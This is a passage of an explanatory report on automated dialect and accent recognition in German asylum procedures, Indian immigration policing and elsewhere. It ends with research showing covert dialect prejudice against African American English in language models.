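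Outsiders can't check the comparison. BAMF originally expected evaluation results in the second quarter of 2018. In July 2022 it told the researcher who had requested information that an evaluation was "still planned". The Nuremberg university carried one out in 2024, but according to Verfassungsblog the results were still unpublished in June 2026, and it was unclear when they would be released.

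BAMF added Pashto, Dari and Farsi to DIAS in July 2022 but dropped Pashto in April 2023. Pashto is a separate language from Persian, and languages are usually easier for classifiers to tell apart than dialects, so the 77.7 percent result for Pashto was poor. Mark Liberman, who directs the Linguistic Data Consortium, had been sceptical from the start. In AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF’s controversial dialect recognition software*, he calls the idea of drawing bright lines between spoken Persian, Dari and Pashto "probably pretty much hopeless", while stressing that Persian is not his field. His objection is stronger for Dari and Farsi, which are two forms of the same language, and BAMF still uses DIAS for both.

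### How often it contradicts applicants

BAMF ran 9,923 tests in 2020, 15,052 in 2021, 29,632 in 2022 and 22,947 in the first half of 2023. In 2021 the software cost €831,060, or about €55 per test. That price helps explain the software's appeal, since three countries had abandoned human analysis because of the cost.

The office records whether each report supports what the applicant said about their origin. In 2022, 22 percent of reports did not, compared with 19 percent in the first half of 2023. The latter would be about 4,400 people if the figure held for every test. The government warns that staff enter these results by hand and that the results are not very reliable.

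| Claimed nationality | Not supported, 2020 | Not supported, 2021 | Not supported, first half of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | 10.9% | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Algeria | 9.1% | 7.7% | 4.2% |
| Iraq | 12.9% | 11.6% | 15.1% |
| Syria | 27.0% | 30.9% | 29.3% |
| Egypt | 18.2% | 33.3% | 40.6% |
| Sudan | 36.0% | 46.2% | 70.6% |
| Yemen | too few cases | 8.7% | 72.2% |

The share of Yemenis whose DIAS results didn't support their claims rose about eightfold between 2021 and early 2022, and it is hard to believe that lying increased that much. The numbers may be small, since the percentages would fit 2 of 23 people in the first period and 13 of 18 in the second, but chance alone is very unlikely to produce such a jump. DIAS has no label for Yemeni or Sudanese Arabic, so staff have to decide whether "Gulf" or "Egyptian" supports the applicant's claim. A new version of the software or a change in how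 staff made that decision could have caused the increase, which the government's reply doesn't discuss.

There are at least two possible explanations for the Syrian figures. Syrians had a good chance of receiving protection in those years, so more people may have falsely claimed to be Syrian. DIAS may also make more mistakes with real Syrians, because many people in the east of the country speak dialects closer to Iraqi Arabic, and for many Kurds Arabic is a second language. A Kurdish model was already planned in 2022, but the list of DIAS models Beck gave in 2026 still did not include one.

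To tell the explanations apart, BAMF would have to compare the reports with cases in which it later learned the truth, for instance from a passport. The government has published no such comparison. Without one, nobody can calculate how many of the people DIAS contradicted had told the truth, because that depends on how common false claims are.

### Syrians and Jordanians

Even if DIAS never made a mistake, it would return "Levantine" for every Syrian, Jordanian, Lebanese and Palestinian speaker of Levantine Arabic. A Jordanian who claimed to be Syrian would get a report that appears to support the claim. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the report is no evidence either way. Further training can't change this, because the label set doesn't distinguish between these nationalities.

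People inside BAMF know about this limitation. Mrkaja describes a conversation in which a BAMF decision-maker gave the example of Daraa to Stephan Scheel, a sociologist at Leuphana University who studies the office's identification technology. Daraa is a Syrian city near the Jordanian border that also figured in one of Matras's cases. People on both sides of the border speak the same dialect, so DIAS can't establish whether someone comes from Daraa. The answer matters to an asylum claim because Syrians were receiving refugee status while Germany, according to Mrkaja, treated Jordan as safe.

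DIAS can be informative when the possible origins belong to different dialect groups. If it is right 87 percent of the time for each group, a Moroccan posing as a Syrian has an 87 percent chance of being labeled "Maghrebi", and a real speaker of Levantine Arabic has at most a 13 percent chance. The likelihood ratio is then at least 0.87 / 0.13, or about 6.7. So the same report can be fairly strong evidence against one false claim and worthless against another, and the officer can't tell which from its percentages.

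The label set may also explain why DIAS results so rarely contradict applicants who say they are Moroccan or Algerian. The single label "Maghrebi" covers Moroccans, Algerians and Tunisians, so DIAS would not detect a false claim to one of these nationalities by someone from another. Few people from elsewhere had a reason to claim these nationalities anyway, since they offered poor prospects of asylum.

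### An indication or a verdict

The government has consistently made modest claims about DIAS. In its 2022 reply, it said that the results "neither confirm nor refute" an applicant's statements and do not count as evidence. It described them as one indication among many that the officer considers in the interview. The government therefore says that DIAS has a recognition rate but no "error rate".

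That last argument doesn't work, because even when a result is only an indication, an officer needs to know how often such results are wrong to decide how much weight to give it.

BAMF's internal guidance also made stronger claims for the software. The voice biometrics section of its staff instructions, the *Dienstanweisung Asylverfahren*, says the software can support the "verification or falsification" of the country of origin. Manzotti likewise criticises the office's guidance for treating DIAS as a way to establish nationality.

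There is less direct evidence of how DIAS affects actual decisions. AlgorithmWatch writes that it has strongly influenced some people's cases, but gives no details. BAMF could not tell Beck exactly how officers weigh the DIAS report in the final decision. Beck argues that the report can still be decisive, because dialect is often the only information about a person without documents apart from their own statements. This is plausible, but showing it would require a sample of decisions in which the DIAS result contradicted the applicant's account, along with the officers' stated reasons.

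The timing of the test may also matter, because an officer who has read that an applicant is probably not Syrian starts the interview with a suspicion. Manzotti finds it hard to believe that this creates no prejudice. The government could reply that the early test helps applicants by letting them explain the contradiction in person instead of reading about it in a rejection letter. That depends on whether the officer treats the report as a reason to ask questions or as proof. Mrkaja reports that the training documents include no guidance on interpreting the results. According to Beck, staff also receive no specific training on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much.

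### Objections under the EU Charter

Beck assesses DIAS against the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which applies because EU law governs the asylum procedure. Beck objects to DIAS under three articles of the Charter but finds no fault with the system's purpose or its basis in the German Asylum Act.

Article 8 requires authorities to process personal data fairly, and Beck doubts that they can do so with old or unsuitable training data. In reply to a request for information, BAMF said that trained linguists regularly check the recordings. But the last proper check took place in 2023, and the office has bought no new training data since. Dialects don't change much in three years, so the age of the data is probably a smaller problem than its coverage. Vallorani points out that linguists know little about the speech of some regions, especially those at war, so people from remote areas and minorities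 may get the wrong label.

The Bundesministerium des Innern's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (2026), an interior ministry draft law from June 2026, would let asylum authorities train and test AI systems on personal data collected for asylum cases, but would require them to ensure that no discriminatory algorithms result. The wording seems broad enough to include voice samples, which would give DIAS thousands of recordings of the people it has to classify.

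But labelling those recordings would be difficult, because BAMF often never finds out where an undocumented applicant comes from. If it used case outcomes as labels, and DIAS had influenced those outcomes, the software would be trained to repeat its own mistakes.

Article 21 prohibits discrimination. Beck is concerned that DIAS works less well for some people, including those from border regions, speakers of minority dialects and refugees who have spent years in several countries. BAMF usually exempts people with a stutter or a lisp, but it can't exempt people with mixed dialects in the same way. It uses DIAS because it doesn't know where they come from, so it can't know beforehand whose speech the software will misclassify. The objection is persuasive in principle, but measuring the disadvantage would require error rates for each group.

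Article 47 guarantees an effective remedy. BAMF tells applicants what the test is for and that the report will go into their file, and they can object to the result in the interview. When members of parliament asked whether applicants could demand a second test or an analysis by a linguist, the government answered only that BAMF itself can order an expert report in exceptional cases. An applicant whose account conflicts with the DIAS result therefore has to contest a percentage without knowing how the software calculated it.

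In 2022 BAMF refused to release its assessment of the system's data protection risks, arguing that applicants could use details of DIAS to practise the sounds and sentence patterns of a country that gave them a better chance of asylum. This may be a real risk, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that dialect is dependable evidence of origin. If a few weeks of practice can fool the software, applicants who lie about their origin may pass by preparing, and honest applicants with unusual accents may still fail.

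Beck found no pending court cases about DIAS in June 2026, and the EUAA's earlier study found no ruling that using DIAS violated human rights. The study also identified 15 judgments on language analysis in general, but found no indication in them that a court had overturned a decision because the authorities had used it. British tribunals have, however, allowed appeals after a linguist showed that a particular analysis was wrong, as in Matras's cases. The lack of cases about DIAS may mean that it does little harm, or that applicants and their lawyers can't tell when it has done harm.

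Manzotti also objects to the standard of proof, arguing that BAMF expects near certainty from applicants but accepts much less from its own software. Its instructions require a DIAS test whenever nationality isn't certain, whereas refugee law generally requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. The comparison isn't quite fair, because doubt that justifies a two-minute test doesn't necessarily justify rejecting an application. It would be fair if an officer rejected someone mainly because of the test.

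### CELIA, a more cautious design

The European project CELIA (Common European Language Indication and Analysis) addresses several of these objections. The Dutch Immigration and Naturalisation Service (IND) leads the project, and the EU co-funds it. Its first phase runs from January 2024 to the end of 2027. The project is developing automatic tools for Arabic and improving the training and certification of human analysts.

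According to the IND's *CELIA* web page, the project distinguishes two kinds of assessment. A language indication is a quick check by software, a human listener or both. An officer should use it only to decide whether the claimed origin is credible or needs further investigation, and should never present it as expert evidence. A language analysis is a full report by a human expert that meets forensic standards. An authority should obtain a full analysis before rejecting someone because of their speech.

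Germany also has two stages, but reserves the second for exceptional cases. CELIA's recommendations require the second stage before speech can be used against the applicant.

The IND also admits that a person's linguistic origin is not always their nationality, for example if they left the country as a child. It therefore wants analysts to know where the applicant claims to have lived and how much schooling they had, whereas DIAS assigns its percentages from the recording alone. Such background information would have helped the young man in Matras's case who had moved from Syria to an Iraqi camp at the age of eight.

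CELIA is working on two kinds of software. One is fully automatic and needs only a recording. The other also needs a transcript to examine how the applicant pronounced particular sounds. It takes more work, but its results may be easier to dispute because an expert for the applicant could listen to the same sounds and disagree.

The project's first phase is meant to establish whether an AI tool can give reliable results at all, and in which cases. No tool will be ready for use before 2028. BAMF, by contrast, ran tens of thousands of tests before its outside evaluation. The IND also rejects the argument that a preliminary check is harmless because a human decides later, and accepts that its tool would count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act.

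CELIA's case for language assessment in general is also worth considering. People can lose their papers or have them stolen, but they keep their native dialect, and nobody can learn one in a few weeks. For an honest applicant without documents, an analysis may be the only independent support for their story. The alternative is often worse, because interpreters sometimes volunteer opinions about an applicant's accent during interviews, and the IND notes that nobody corrects their errors or checks them for bias.

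However, the recommendations are not binding. Each authority can decide how to use the results, so a government could buy the quick tool and skip the slow analysis. Even a quick check used as intended would disadvantage applicants with mixed dialects, who would face further investigation more often than others. The IND also doesn't say on its page how fine the labels will be. If the program can only return "Levantine", it would be unable to tell a Syrian from a Jordanian, however carefully it was validated.

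### A European service and faster screening

BAMF had hoped to bring other countries into a common system based on DIAS. It demonstrated the software in Norway and Switzerland and discussed cooperation with both, and with Austria, Finland, Greece, Lithuania, the Netherlands and Sweden. The EUAA took up the idea of a shared service. Its 2022 study compared three options: a platform for exchanging information, common guidelines and training, and a European service with a pool of experts and an AI tool for quick indications.

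The study rated each option from −3 to +3 on eleven criteria. The European service scored highest with 17 points, ahead of the guidelines with 11 and the platform with 8, although it got −3 for its legal basis because countries would have to share applicants' recordings. The criteria included cost, ease of access and consistency with EU policy, but none measured whether the assessments would be accurate. The ranking therefore concerns administration and gives no reason to think that the AI tool would work.

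In 2023 the agency announced a ten-year project to build such a service. In November 2024 Manzotti expected it to rely largely on the German software, which the EUAA had praised in its strategy as fast and reliable. Since then the Dutch-led project has taken on developing new tools, while an EUAA working group handles contacts with interested countries and prepares for a wider rollout. A European tool may therefore be better tested than Manzotti feared.

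Automatic dialect recognition would operate under the EU's Pact on Migration and Asylum, which is due to apply from June 2026 and introduces a screening before applicants formally enter the asylum system. Officials have seven days at the border, or three days inside a country, to check a person's identity, health and security risk and to record an indication of their nationality. People from countries whose citizens rarely receive asylum then go into a border procedure with fewer safeguards, as do those who conceal their nationality.

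The screening regulation doesn't mention language analysis, but it allows officials to use information "provided by or obtained from" the applicant. Manzotti argues that this wording is broad enough to cover a speech sample. An applicant can have a note added to the form if the recorded nationality is wrong, but can't challenge the entry during the screening. Correcting the entry later can be very difficult, and an appeal against a rejection in the border procedure may not stop deportation.

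These deadlines could undo CELIA's main safeguard. A program can return a label in minutes, but officials would often be unable to find a qualified analyst, record up to an hour of speech and obtain a forensic report within seven days. If they doubted someone's nationality, they would then have only the program's label to rely on. A Syrian with an Iraqi accent could end up in the border procedure before any expert had heard the recording.

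## Accent screening by police and migration enforcement

Asylum applicants ask the state to examine their claims, but police who screen people by accent choose whom to test, and many of those people are citizens who have made no claim. The Indian state of Maharashtra plans to automate this kind of screening.

### The Maharashtra tool

On 11 January 2026, Maharashtra's chief minister, Devendra Fadnavis, launched his alliance's manifesto for municipal elections with the promise that "with AI, we'll identify and deport 100% Bangladeshis". Citing the Hindustan Times, Gupta (2026) reports in *Maharashtra, IIT Bombay Plans AI-Based Language Tool To Flag Suspected Bangladeshi Nationals* that the state's information technology department was developing the tool with IIT Bombay, a leading Indian engineering university, for 30 million rupees. The tool would use a person's accent, tone and choice of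 words to flag suspected Bangladeshis and Rohingya, a mostly Muslim and mostly stateless people from Myanmar. Fadnavis said the tool was 60 percent reliable after three months of work and would be "foolproof" in another six months.

Nobody has published how the developers measured the 60 percent accuracy figure. If they tested the tool on equal numbers of Indians and Bangladeshis, random guessing would have been right about 50 percent of the time. Maitra (2026), in *India Is Using AI to Police Identity and Expel Minorities*, misreads Fadnavis's figure as the error rate. A program that was wrong 60 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question would become 60 percent accurate if its users reversed its answers.

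If the tool's 60 percent accuracy holds for both foreign nationals and citizens, and 5 percent of the people screened are foreign nationals, it would flag 30 foreign nationals and 380 citizens in a screening of 1,000 people. Only about 7 percent of those flagged would be foreign nationals. The tool would also miss 20 of the 50 foreign nationals, which seems inconsistent with deporting all of them. Even at 95 percent accuracy, half of the people it flagged would be citizens.

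The six months ended in July. On 30 March, Fadnavis told reporters that police would get the tools once testing was complete, according to Lokmat Times' *Maha to deploy AI tools against illegal immigrants, drugs* (2026). The latest official statement is a written reply to the state assembly on 8 December. In it, the state said it was taking steps to introduce a "Voice Recognition System" to identify illegal Bangladeshi citizens, with money from a police modernisation scheme, according to Prokerala's *No record of Rohingyas, Bangladeshis involved in drugs or trafficking in 2026*. A subheading in Prahaar (2026), a Marathi newspaper, describes the system as adopted, but Prokerala's wording suggests that police did not yet have it.

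The reply, as reported, does not mention IIT Bombay, so this may be a different product. "Voice recognition" often means recognising a particular person's voice. Such a system could help police identify deported people who return under another name, and it would not need to distinguish Bengali dialects.

No test results, confirmed deployments or lawsuits over the tool appear to be public. IIT Bombay and the state's top information technology official refused to answer questions from Scroll, an Indian news site. The minister for information technology said the chief minister's office was handling the project and that he did not know the "finer details", although officials had described it as his department's work.

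### Bengali on both sides of the border

Bengali is the main language of Bangladesh and the neighbouring Indian state of West Bengal, and is also spoken by many people in Assam and Tripura. Millions of people crossed the border between the two countries after the partition of British India created it in 1947, and during the 1971 war that created Bangladesh. Gorky Chakraborty of the Institute of Development Studies in Kolkata told Scroll that these families still speak as they did before they moved.

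Adil Hossain, a political anthropologist at Azim Premji University, told Scroll that people in Nadia, one of nine West Bengal districts on the border, talk like people in Chuadanga, the Bangladeshi district opposite. Hindus and Muslims from the same place also share an accent, which Hossain said comes "from geography not religion". Indians in Assam's Barak Valley speak Sylheti, the dialect of Bangladesh's Sylhet district.

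Arijit Mukherjee, an AI researcher, told Scroll that no unique markers distinguish Indian from Bangladeshi Bengali, and that a credible tool would need thousands of recordings from each region. Even without unique markers, a classifier with enough data could probably distinguish most Kolkata speakers from most Dhaka speakers by combining many weak cues. But for someone from Nadia, on the Indian side of the border, the likelihood ratio would be close to 1, because the same speech is about as likely on either side. More recordings from Nadia and Chuadanga, in Bangladesh, would mainly confirm that people in the two districts sound alike.

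An average accuracy figure would hide this problem. A test with many city speakers could produce a high score, while the police in Mumbai used the tool on labourers from border villages. Babar Ali Mandal, a footwear maker in Mumbai's Govandi slum, grew up 50 kilometres from Bangladesh and moved to the city from Nadia in 1997. He told Scroll that people in his village speak much as people do across the border, and that he could one day be wrongfully deported, as others had been.

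Word choice raises a separate problem because vocabulary partly follows religion. Hindus who speak Bengali mostly call water *jol*, while Muslims in both countries mostly call it *pani*. About nine in ten Bangladeshis are Muslim, compared with just over a quarter of people in West Bengal. A classifier trained on recordings from the two places could learn to treat *pani* as a sign of being Bangladeshi and flag Indian Muslims more often than Indian Hindus from the same street. For this reason, Maitra expects the tool to become a proxy for religion. Comparing error rates for Hindus and Muslims from the same districts could settle the question.

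The Rohingya speak a language close to that of Chittagong, in south-eastern Bangladesh, and few Indian citizens speak anything like it. A program might therefore tell Rohingya from people from West Bengal fairly well, but it would have more trouble telling them from Bangladeshis from Chittagong, who have a country to return to. According to 360info, India pushed 100 Rohingya refugees into Bangladesh in May 2025, although they come from Myanmar.

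### The promise of a document check

Officials reply that the tool would only help with first screening. The Observer Post's *Maharashtra developing AI tool with IIT Bombay to identify ‘illegal Bangladeshis’* quotes one as saying that once the system flags someone, police will check documents to establish nationality. If that check were quick and reliable, a wrongly flagged citizen would lose an hour or so, and even a weak tool might save police some time.

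But the reply works only if documents can clear people, and Fadnavis himself has cast doubt on that. He alleges that many immigrants first enter West Bengal, obtain forged papers there and then travel to other states. An officer who believes this would expect an impostor to carry a West Bengal voter card. The software's flag can make genuine papers look suspicious, and the document check is then no longer independent of the software.

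Police have rejected genuine papers without using any software. 360info reports that authorities in the southern state of Karnataka detained Palash and Shukla Adhikary, a couple from West Bengal, for nearly a year with their two-year-old son. Their family produced a voter card, a biometric identity card, a tax card, life insurance certificates and vehicle registration papers, but the police accepted none of these as proof of citizenship.

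In June 2025 Maharashtra ordered officials to search for illegal immigrants by examining welfare recipients' documents. Two lawyers at the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, point out in The Quint's *Can an Algorithm Decide Who Belongs?* that officials using the tool would instead decide whose documents to examine based on how people speak. Someone with an unremarkable accent and forged papers might never have those papers checked.

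### Detentions of Bengali-speaking citizens

Maharashtra announced the tool during a campaign in which police had already mistaken Indian citizens for Bangladeshis. After an order from India's home ministry in May 2025, several states began rounding up Bengali-speaking migrant workers. 360info cites reports from June 2025 of 300 people detained in Rajasthan, 444 in Odisha and nine in Chhattisgarh. All three states were governed by the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which also governs India and is Fadnavis's party. Migrants said police picked them out by their language and often by their *lungi*, a wrapped cloth that many Indians associate with Muslims.

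Police in different states picked up at least seven Bengali workers who ended up in Bangladesh without due process. Two of them, Nazimuddin Mondal and Mehboob Sheikh, said they had been held without charge, beaten and pushed across the border. They came home only after their families got the West Bengal government to intervene. Scroll reports that in the same month Maharashtra police picked up four West Bengal men living in Mira Bhayandar, near Mumbai, who were also forced into Bangladesh and later brought back. The total number of citizens expelled is unknown, but Human Rights Watch, cited by The Quint, found that many of the hundreds of Bengali Muslims India expelled were Indian citizens.

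A welfare board for West Bengal's migrant workers took the detentions to India's Supreme Court. The Wire reports that the judges acknowledged illegal immigration as a problem but asked the government to clarify whether officials were presuming that speakers of a "particular language" were foreign. In The Leaflet's *Can the government presume a person is Bangladeshi simply for speaking Bengali?*, the board's lawyer, Prashant Bhushan, describes a pregnant woman whom the authorities pushed into Bangladesh without determining her nationality. Bangladesh then arrested her for being Indian. The Calcutta High Court later set her deportation aside, and she returned in December 2025.

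Deportations from Maharashtra rose sharply without the use of AI. Official figures in Deccan Chronicle's *Maha Govt. Plans Statewide Crackdown On Bangladeshi Infiltration* put deportations of Bangladeshis at 202 in 2024 and 2,376 in 2025. Mumbai assigned five officers at every police station to the task, and building contractors had to give the police details of their workers.

The December reply to the assembly has newer figures for Mumbai. It lists 1,225 deportations of Bangladeshis and Rohingya in 2024 and 2025 combined, and 1,227 in the first ten months of 2026. Arrests fell. Of the 991 in the three-year total, only 41 were in 2026 (Mhamunkar, 2026, *Mumbai Records 991 Arrests And 2,452 Deportations Of Bangladeshi Nationals And Rohingyas*). If the figures are comparable, most people are now deported without a criminal arrest, which probably means that fewer see a judge first. That would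 make a mistaken flag harder to correct.

BJP legislators had also asked whether these immigrants were involved in drug dealing and human trafficking. The government replied that it had found no such case in 2026. So even correctly labelling someone "Bangladeshi" would have given the police no reason to suspect them of those crimes.

### Judging accents by ear

In South Africa, members of the public use language to decide who belongs. *Why linguistic profiling in an era of migration and social tension* (Mhlanga, 2026) describes typical scenes: a shopper in Cape Town asked "Where are you really from?" because of their accent, a taxi passenger in Johannesburg harassed for speaking Shona, Chichewa or French, and a job applicant in Durban whose isiZulu has the wrong regional inflection. The Durban applicant could easily be South African, because isiZulu has regional accents within the country.

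Attackers used the same kind of test during South Africa's riots of May 2008. They asked people for the isiZulu word for "elbow", *indololwane*, which many South Africans with another first language don't know. Of the 62 people killed, 21 were South African, though nobody knows how many of them had failed a language test.

In the United States, accent has been one of several grounds for immigration stops. In July 2025, a federal judge in Los Angeles barred agents from stopping people solely because of four factors, alone or combined: apparent race or ethnicity, speaking Spanish or accented English, presence at a place such as a car wash or bus stop, and type of work. On 8 September, in *Noem v. Vasquez Perdomo*, the Supreme Court suspended that order while the government appealed.

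The majority gave no reasons. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in a concurrence that ethnicity alone can't justify a stop but can count alongside other factors, and that agents promptly release citizens and legal residents. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent objected that the four factors describe many people who are in the country lawfully, and pointed to citizens agents had treated roughly. One plaintiff, a US citizen, said agents had pushed him against a fence and asked which hospital he was born in.

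Kavanaugh cited an estimate that about 10 percent of people in the Los Angeles region are there illegally. Nearly half of the region's residents are Latino. Even if everyone there illegally were Latino, about four in five Latinos in the region would be there lawfully, so looking Latino or speaking Spanish is weak evidence that someone is there illegally. Having a low-wage job adds less to that evidence than it seems to, because Latino citizens often have such jobs too.

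The order did not settle whether such stops are legal. In October 2025 ProPublica reported that immigration agents had held more than 170 US citizens that year, for various reasons. In December, in a footnote to his opinion in *Trump v. Illinois*, Kavanaugh wrote that officers must not base immigration stops or arrests inside the country on race or ethnicity. He did not mention accent, and agents who may not rely on ethnicity could still single out many of the same people by listening for Spanish.

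### Minority-language speech in China

Discussions of voice surveillance in China often run together speech recognition, which turns speech into text, speaker identification and dialect classification.

The best-documented police use is speaker identification. Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that the Chinese authorities were collecting voice samples for a national database and working with the company iFlytek on a pilot system to recognize particular people's voices in telephone calls. Police in Anhui province had collected 70,000 samples by 2015. In part of Xinjiang, the home region of the Uyghurs, passport applicants had to give a voice sample. The collection there may have disproportionately affected Uyghurs, but a voice database can identify individuals without detecting a Uyghur accent.

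*The Party's AI*, a 2025 report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes state-backed work on language models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, partly to monitor public opinion in those languages. Such a system may first have to identify the language, but it can then analyse the content of what people say or write without guessing their ethnicity.

Neither report documents police using a dialect classifier to sort people into ethnic groups. The Chinese state has less need for one than Maharashtra does, because every Chinese identity card already states the holder's ethnicity. The danger to Uyghurs and Tibetans comes from better speech recognition in their languages, which they also need for voice assistants and automatic subtitles.

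### What software would add

Accent profiling already exists in India, where people misjudged Bengali speakers by ear in 2025, and the tool would make it much cheaper. Over a million screenings, the 30 million rupees come to 30 rupees each, before the cost of officers' time. On the assumptions used earlier, those screenings would flag 410,000 people, of whom 380,000 would be citizens. Maharashtra's police could hardly examine that many sets of documents carefully. They would have to either ignore most of the flags, which would protect citizens, or make the checks superficial, which would not.

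Maitra argues that software also makes the same mistake about the same dialect every time, whereas human experts' mistakes are scattered. Human errors are less random than this suggests, since officers can share a prejudice. Still, a footwear maker from Nadia who is stopped in two parts of Mumbai might meet one officer who knows West Bengal. If both officers used the same program, it would probably flag him twice.

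A percentage from a computer can also seem more objective than an officer's opinion. Maitra thinks IIT Bombay's name will add to the tool's credibility. *Citizenship at the Altar of Algorithms* (Iram and Hannan, 2026) describes a precedent from Delhi, where police investigating riots counted any facial recognition match above 80 percent as a positive identification without disclosing how accurate the software was.

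Software could, in principle, be fairer than officers. Nobody knows how often a Mumbai constable mistakes an Indian for a Bangladeshi, but researchers could test a program on thousands of speakers of known nationality and publish its errors by district and religion. A program could also keep every recording and score for a court to review. Maharashtra has not announced a public test or a requirement to keep these records. Officers would also still choose whom to record. Even if a program had equal error rates for Hindus and Muslims, it would wrongly flag more Muslim than Hindu citizens if police mostly stopped Muslims, for example by picking out men in lungis.

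To dispute a result, a flagged person would need the recording, the score, the list of possible labels and time to find an expert. The British asylum applicants whom Matras helped had a tribunal and a recording he could analyse. The workers whom India pushed into Bangladesh in 2025 had no hearing. The Internet Freedom Foundation lawyers note that the state has not said how someone could challenge a wrong identification, or whether documents and witnesses would outweigh the tool's result. Iram and Hannan argue that this would violate India's constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, which also covers non-citizens. They add that broad exemptions in India's data protection law would make it hard to find out how the tool works.

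The legal basis for recording people is also uncertain. Maitra points out that India's Immigration and Foreigners Act of 2025 allows the authorities to collect biometric voice data from foreigners. Police who used that power to screen a Bengali speaker would have to assume the person was a foreigner before the tool had analysed any speech.

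## How systems attach stereotypes and penalties to a dialect

The tool that Maharashtra is planning would give police a label, which a court could at least ask about. A landlord who turns down a caller because of an accent produces no such label, and neither does a program that ranks tenants or scores job interviews. The program's developers may never have trained it to tell dialects apart, but it still penalizes speakers of African American English (AAE) if it rates a statement lower in AAE than in standard English.

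People also attach stereotypes to dialects. Chowdhury Abdullah, a computer scientist, grew up in Chittagong, Bangladesh, speaking a dialect that many Bangladeshis look down on. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) reports that people who heard it would guess where he came from and then make assumptions about his education and abilities.

When no label gives the correct answer, researchers can't count errors, so they use a matched-guise test. They keep the message the same, change only the dialect or accent, and compare the resulting judgments.

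### Phone calls to landlords

The psychologist Wallace Lambert and his colleagues introduced the method in Montreal in 1960. Listeners heard a text read aloud in English and in French and rated each reader's personality, without knowing that the same bilingual speakers read both versions. If listeners consistently rated the same speaker differently in the two languages, the language was the likely reason.

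In *Perceptual and Phonetic Experiments on American English Dialect Identification* (1999), Purnell, Idsardi and Baugh tested whether landlords respond differently to different dialects. Baugh, a linguist who can speak AAE, Chicano English and standard American English, phoned landlords around San Francisco who had advertised apartments. He opened with the same sentence each time and changed only the dialect. In Woodside, a rich and mostly white town, standard English got him an appointment about 70 percent of the time, AAE 29 percent and Chicano English 22 percent. In East Palo Alto, where most residents were Black or Latino, AAE got him appointments most often. In a separate experiment, listeners who heard only the word "hello" identified the dialect more often than they would have by guessing.

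The difference between the two towns suggests that landlords did not merely find AAE hard to understand, because calls in AAE should then have done badly everywhere. The experiment's weakness is that one man made all the calls and knew their purpose, so he could have unintentionally sounded less friendly in some dialects. But the sociologists Douglas Massey and Garvey Lundy ran similar telephone audits a few years later. According to Abdullah's summary of this research in Smith (2026), *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, landlords offered callers who sounded Black fewer viewings and less information, often before asking about income or credit history.

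Dialect also affects how people judge a speaker they already know to be Black. In a 2022 experiment by King and colleagues, people who heard a Black speaker give an alibi judged the speaker to be more criminal, less educated and less trustworthy when the alibi was in AAE than when it was in standard English.

### Trait associations in word probabilities

In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the matched-guise test to language models. They examined 12 models from the GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families. These models are now old, but most work on the subject is still based on their method.

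A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. The researchers put a tweet into an unfinished sentence such as *A person who says "…" tends to be*, without mentioning race, and recorded the probabilities of words like "lazy" and "intelligent". They did this with both an AAE and a standard English version of each tweet. In one pair, about the relief of waking from a bad dream, the AAE version ends with "cus they be feelin too real" and the standard one with "because they feel too real".

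They had 2,019 such pairs, each made up of an AAE tweet and its translation into standard English. For a given word, the association with AAE is the average over all n pairs of

log [P(word | AAE version) / P(word | standard version)]

A positive result means the word is more probable after AAE. Suppose "lazy" has a probability of 0.006 after one AAE tweet and 0.004 after its translation, while for a second pair the probabilities are 0.003 and 0.004. The natural logarithms of the two ratios are 0.41 and −0.29, so the average is 0.06, a slight association with AAE. These probabilities are so small that a user would rarely see "lazy" in the output, but comparing them across thousands of texts can reveal a consistent difference. The exact wording of a prompt can affect the probabilities unpredictably, so the researchers averaged over several prompts. They had to adapt the calculation for GPT-4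 because OpenAI restricted access to its probabilities.

They also ran a version with texts that did not match in meaning, using 2,000 AAE and standard English tweets from the collection that Blodgett and colleagues had sorted with census data. The results were consistent with those for the matched pairs, and the paper reports the two together.

### Traits, jobs and verdicts

Hofmann and colleagues took their list of traits from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies that has asked Americans since 1933 which adjectives they associate with various ethnic groups. This let them compare the models' associations with those of people in different periods. They also asked the models about African Americans directly.

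| Who or what was tested | Five strongest associations |
|---|---|
| People asked about Black Americans, 1933 | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid |
| People asked about Black Americans, 2012 | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive |
| GPT-4, asked about African Americans | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |
| GPT-4, given text in AAE | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

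The researchers call the stereotypes in direct answers overt and those associated with dialect covert. In all five model families, the covert stereotypes were more negative than any recorded in the human studies and most similar to those from 1933. The overt stereotypes were much more positive, so a test that only asked GPT-4 about African Americans would have missed the covert ones.

Next, the researchers replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. The average association with AAE was −0.046, meaning a job title was roughly 5 percent less probable after AAE than after standard English. The occupations most associated with AAE included cook, soldier, guard, singer and comedian, while psychologist, professor and economist were among the least associated. An occupation's association with AAE was clearly linked to its prestige, explaining about 19 percent of the variation among the occupations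 with a prestige rating.

In the last experiments, the models judged defendants in imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant. Asked whether to convict or acquit someone accused of an unspecified crime, the models chose conviction in 68.7 percent of cases with AAE and 62.1 percent with standard English. Asked whether a first-degree murderer should get a life sentence or death, they chose death in 27.7 percent of cases with AAE and 22.8 percent with standard English. The base version of T5 was an exception in the murder cases. The rates are meaningless on their own because a tweet is not a sensible basis for a conviction, but the differences matter because texts with the same meaning should get the same judgment.

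### Why better training did not remove it

Larger models were better at predicting African American English (AAE) text and had less overt prejudice, but they had more covert prejudice. So the covert prejudice did not come from a failure to understand the dialect.

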